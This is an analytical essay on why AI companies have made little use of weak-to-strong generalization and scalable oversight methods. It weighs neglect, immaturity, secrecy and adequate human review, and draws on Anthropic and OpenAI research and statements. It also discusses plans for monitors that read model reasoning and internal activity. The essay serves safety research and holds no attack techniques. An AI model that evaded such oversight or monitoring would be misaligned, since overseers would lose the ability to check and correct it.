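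The low uptake of weak-to-strong methods is therefore evidence against them, but it may not be strong evidence, because the savings may be too small to motivate companies. Training Claude 3.5 Haiku used nearly 400,000 comparisons. At a hypothetical $5 each, they would cost about $2 million. A major developer could easily lose more than that if the new labels made its assistant noticeably worse.

Product teams also need more than a high PGR. In another invented example, a weak teacher picks the better of two responses 65% of the time, and a reward model trained on human labels does so 75% of the time. If the human-trained model is the ceiling, a student with a PGR of 0.8 would reach 73%. That PGR would be an excellent research result, far above OpenAI's figures for reward modeling, but a company that adopted the student would be replacing its reward model with a worse one.

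The method would be most valuable for tasks that people can't judge, because companies couldn't pay for human labels instead. But a company would also find it hardest to tell whether the method had worked on those tasks.

### The case for immaturity

Product teams have had good reasons to wait. No published method works reliably across tasks, and OpenAI got its worst results on reward modeling, the task closest to product training. The correction method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no measurable difference.

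A method that does well on a benchmark may still be awkward to use in production. Wen and colleagues pointed out that it would have to run efficiently on the company's hardware and fit into its existing systems. With its example settings, the method they tried queries the student six times per comparison. 400,000 comparisons would therefore take 2.4 million queries before training starts, followed by repeated rounds of finetuning. A large developer could run this, but its engineers would need a reason to build and maintain the extra steps.

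Slow progress on a related problem is better evidence of immaturity. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that his team had focused its scalable oversight research for much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult tasks without a clear-cut way to score the answers, and had made little progress. He didn't know why. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, which would leave its techniques with little to improve.

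Neglect can't easily explain that result, because a motivated team at a leading company had spent months on the problem. However, Leike was describing scalable oversight as a whole, and he mentioned weak-to-strong generalization more favorably, as one of the areas where researchers can measure progress.

In January 2025, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposed a more general standard in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), which gave his personal views. He expected future AI systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he doubted that a safety approach would work on future models if it showed no sign of working on today's. He did not discuss weak-to-strong generalization, which gets a mixed result by this standard. The effect is easy to produce in current models, but researchers haven't found a dependable way to use it.

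The standard may also be unfair to this method, which is meant for supervisors who can't judge the student's work. As long as people can judge that work, the method will look less useful than ordinary supervision.

### Did Anthropic give the method a fair trial?

Anthropic offers the best test of whether neglect or immaturity explains the low uptake, because it had a motive to make the method work and the infrastructure to try it on a large model. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both co-wrote the original OpenAI paper, worked on Anthropic's 2026 study. If OpenAI's neglect were the whole explanation, the research should have revived at a more sympathetic company, and to some extent it did.

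Leike's main reason for continuing was the possible use of weak-to-strong methods in alignment research, which had little to do with consumer products. Explaining in an April post on X why Anthropic had given this problem to its AI agents, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research has no score like PGR and takes judgment to evaluate. If the agents find a weak-to-strong method that works in general, developers could use it to train agents to judge that kind of research, where people can offer only weak supervision.

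This was close to the Superalignment team's original plan to automate alignment research. It also means that the first important use of a weak-to-strong method might be in training an AI researcher inside a laboratory, rather than in a chat assistant, so looking only at released products could miss it.

But Anthropic's trial on Claude was small. Wen and colleagues tested one idea with one simple method of eliciting the model's preferences, and they suspected that this method had failed to draw out the model's knowledge.

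The choice of models is another reason to be careful. The agents developed their methods on two small models, as part of a fellowship program in which Anthropic uses openly available models for every project. Wen and colleagues noted that methods found on small models might not work on large ones, and that ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models but might succeed on more capable ones. The agents may therefore have rejected some of the methods most likely to help Claude.

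The search for new methods cost about $18,000, so money was not the main obstacle. Wen and colleagues said that alignment research had far more promising directions than researchers. Anthropic might therefore have stopped after one production trial because its researchers had better things to do, even if management would have paid for more. That would still be thin investment, but for a different reason than putting products ahead of safety. The company is also partly responsible for the shortage, since it could have hired more researchers or moved some from other work.

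Both explanations fit internal coherence maximization less well. Anthropic clearly invested in it and the results were good, but the company has not reported using it in a released model. The most likely reason is that Anthropic already had human labels and would have gained little by replacing them with labels that were only about as good.

### When people can still check the work

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considered whether developers had yet run into the problem of overseeing AI smarter than themselves. "I would say, no, not really!" he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). He wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reading records of their work. Some records were long enough that AI assistance was very useful, but nothing the models had done in them was beyond human understanding.

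Hubinger added that the alignment training of Anthropic's released models relied heavily on people reviewing the results and making changes. On this account, companies didn't adopt weak-to-strong methods because human ratings, AI graders and programs that check answers were still good enough for most purposes.

OpenAI also no longer expected artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in a single sudden moment, as it explained in *How we think about safety and alignment*. If progress is gradual, a company can use what it learns from each model to correct the next, so it is less urgent to perfect a method in advance for a supervisor who is suddenly and completely outmatched.

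If substitutes explain the low uptake, interest in weak supervision should grow as checking gets harder. The evidence is mixed. Hubinger thought models were becoming capable enough to make scalable oversight practical, and wanted methods that could work without correct answers from people. Anthropic's study of automated researchers followed five months later.

OpenAI took a different approach. By September 2026, Pachocki was warning that training results become harder to interpret as models improve. He called generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, which is close to the aim OpenAI had set the Superalignment team. But he said the company had no satisfactory theory of it and was unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

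He planned to make written reasoning easier to monitor, train monitors that read a model's internal activity, and build an automated researcher to help with alignment. Checking had become harder, and OpenAI responded mainly by looking for better ways to check. This suggests the company still took the problem seriously but didn't think weak-to-strong training was the most promising solution.

### Could companies be using it quietly?

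Companies have a motive to hide a method that works. Delaney and colleagues noted that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. A method that replaced human labels without lowering quality would be a good example of such research. The published record could therefore make the field look less successful than it is, because companies may keep successful methods secret.

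For simple uses of weaker models, this is plausible, since the documented cases come from the developers that publish the most about their training.

A company is much less likely to have secretly found a general way to supervise work beyond human judgment. Leike called such supervision the hard problem of alignment and said it was still unsolved. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Companies protecting a trade secret could easily have said less. Anthropic also published its failed trial on Claude, so it doesn't hide everything it learns about these methods.

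These statements don't rule out a more limited use, such as correcting a small share of the labels for a reward model. A company could do that without solving the larger problem, and outsiders would have no way to know.

### How too little investment can keep a method immature

Neglect and immaturity can also reinforce each other. Academics mostly work with small models, but some methods may only work on large ones. Few organizations outside the leading companies can test those methods at full scale and then use the results to train an assistant. Companies prefer research that is likely to produce useful results soon, so they run few such tests. Weak-to-strong generalization then lacks the evidence that would justify spending more on it.

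Barak, who worked at OpenAI, thought ordinary market incentives would be too slow to make AI safe. He accepted that safety would become essential to useful products, but pointed out that institutions take time to adapt and that safety research takes time too. He wanted companies always to reserve a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power for safety research, monitoring and other protections. He argued for this eighteen months after OpenAI had made a similar pledge.

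Underinvestment can't explain all the disappointing results, though. Academics have spent three years looking for better methods on small models, where computing power is not a serious obstacle, and they still haven't found one that works across tasks. Leike's team made little progress on fuzzy tasks despite a sustained effort.

A larger trial on Claude would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could test several of the agents' methods instead of one, let the model reason before it chooses between responses, and train an assistant against the best resulting reward model. They would also need to compare that assistant with one trained on human labels, since a product team would make the same comparison.

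One failed attempt is only weak evidence that the methods are immature. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance these methods are ready for large models, and that each method has a 40% chance of working in a given trial if they are ready and a 5% chance if they aren't. After one failure, the probability that they are ready falls from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 39%. After five independent failures, it falls to about 9%. Five trials that all asked the model for its preferences in the same ineffective way would not be independent, so they would be much weaker evidence.
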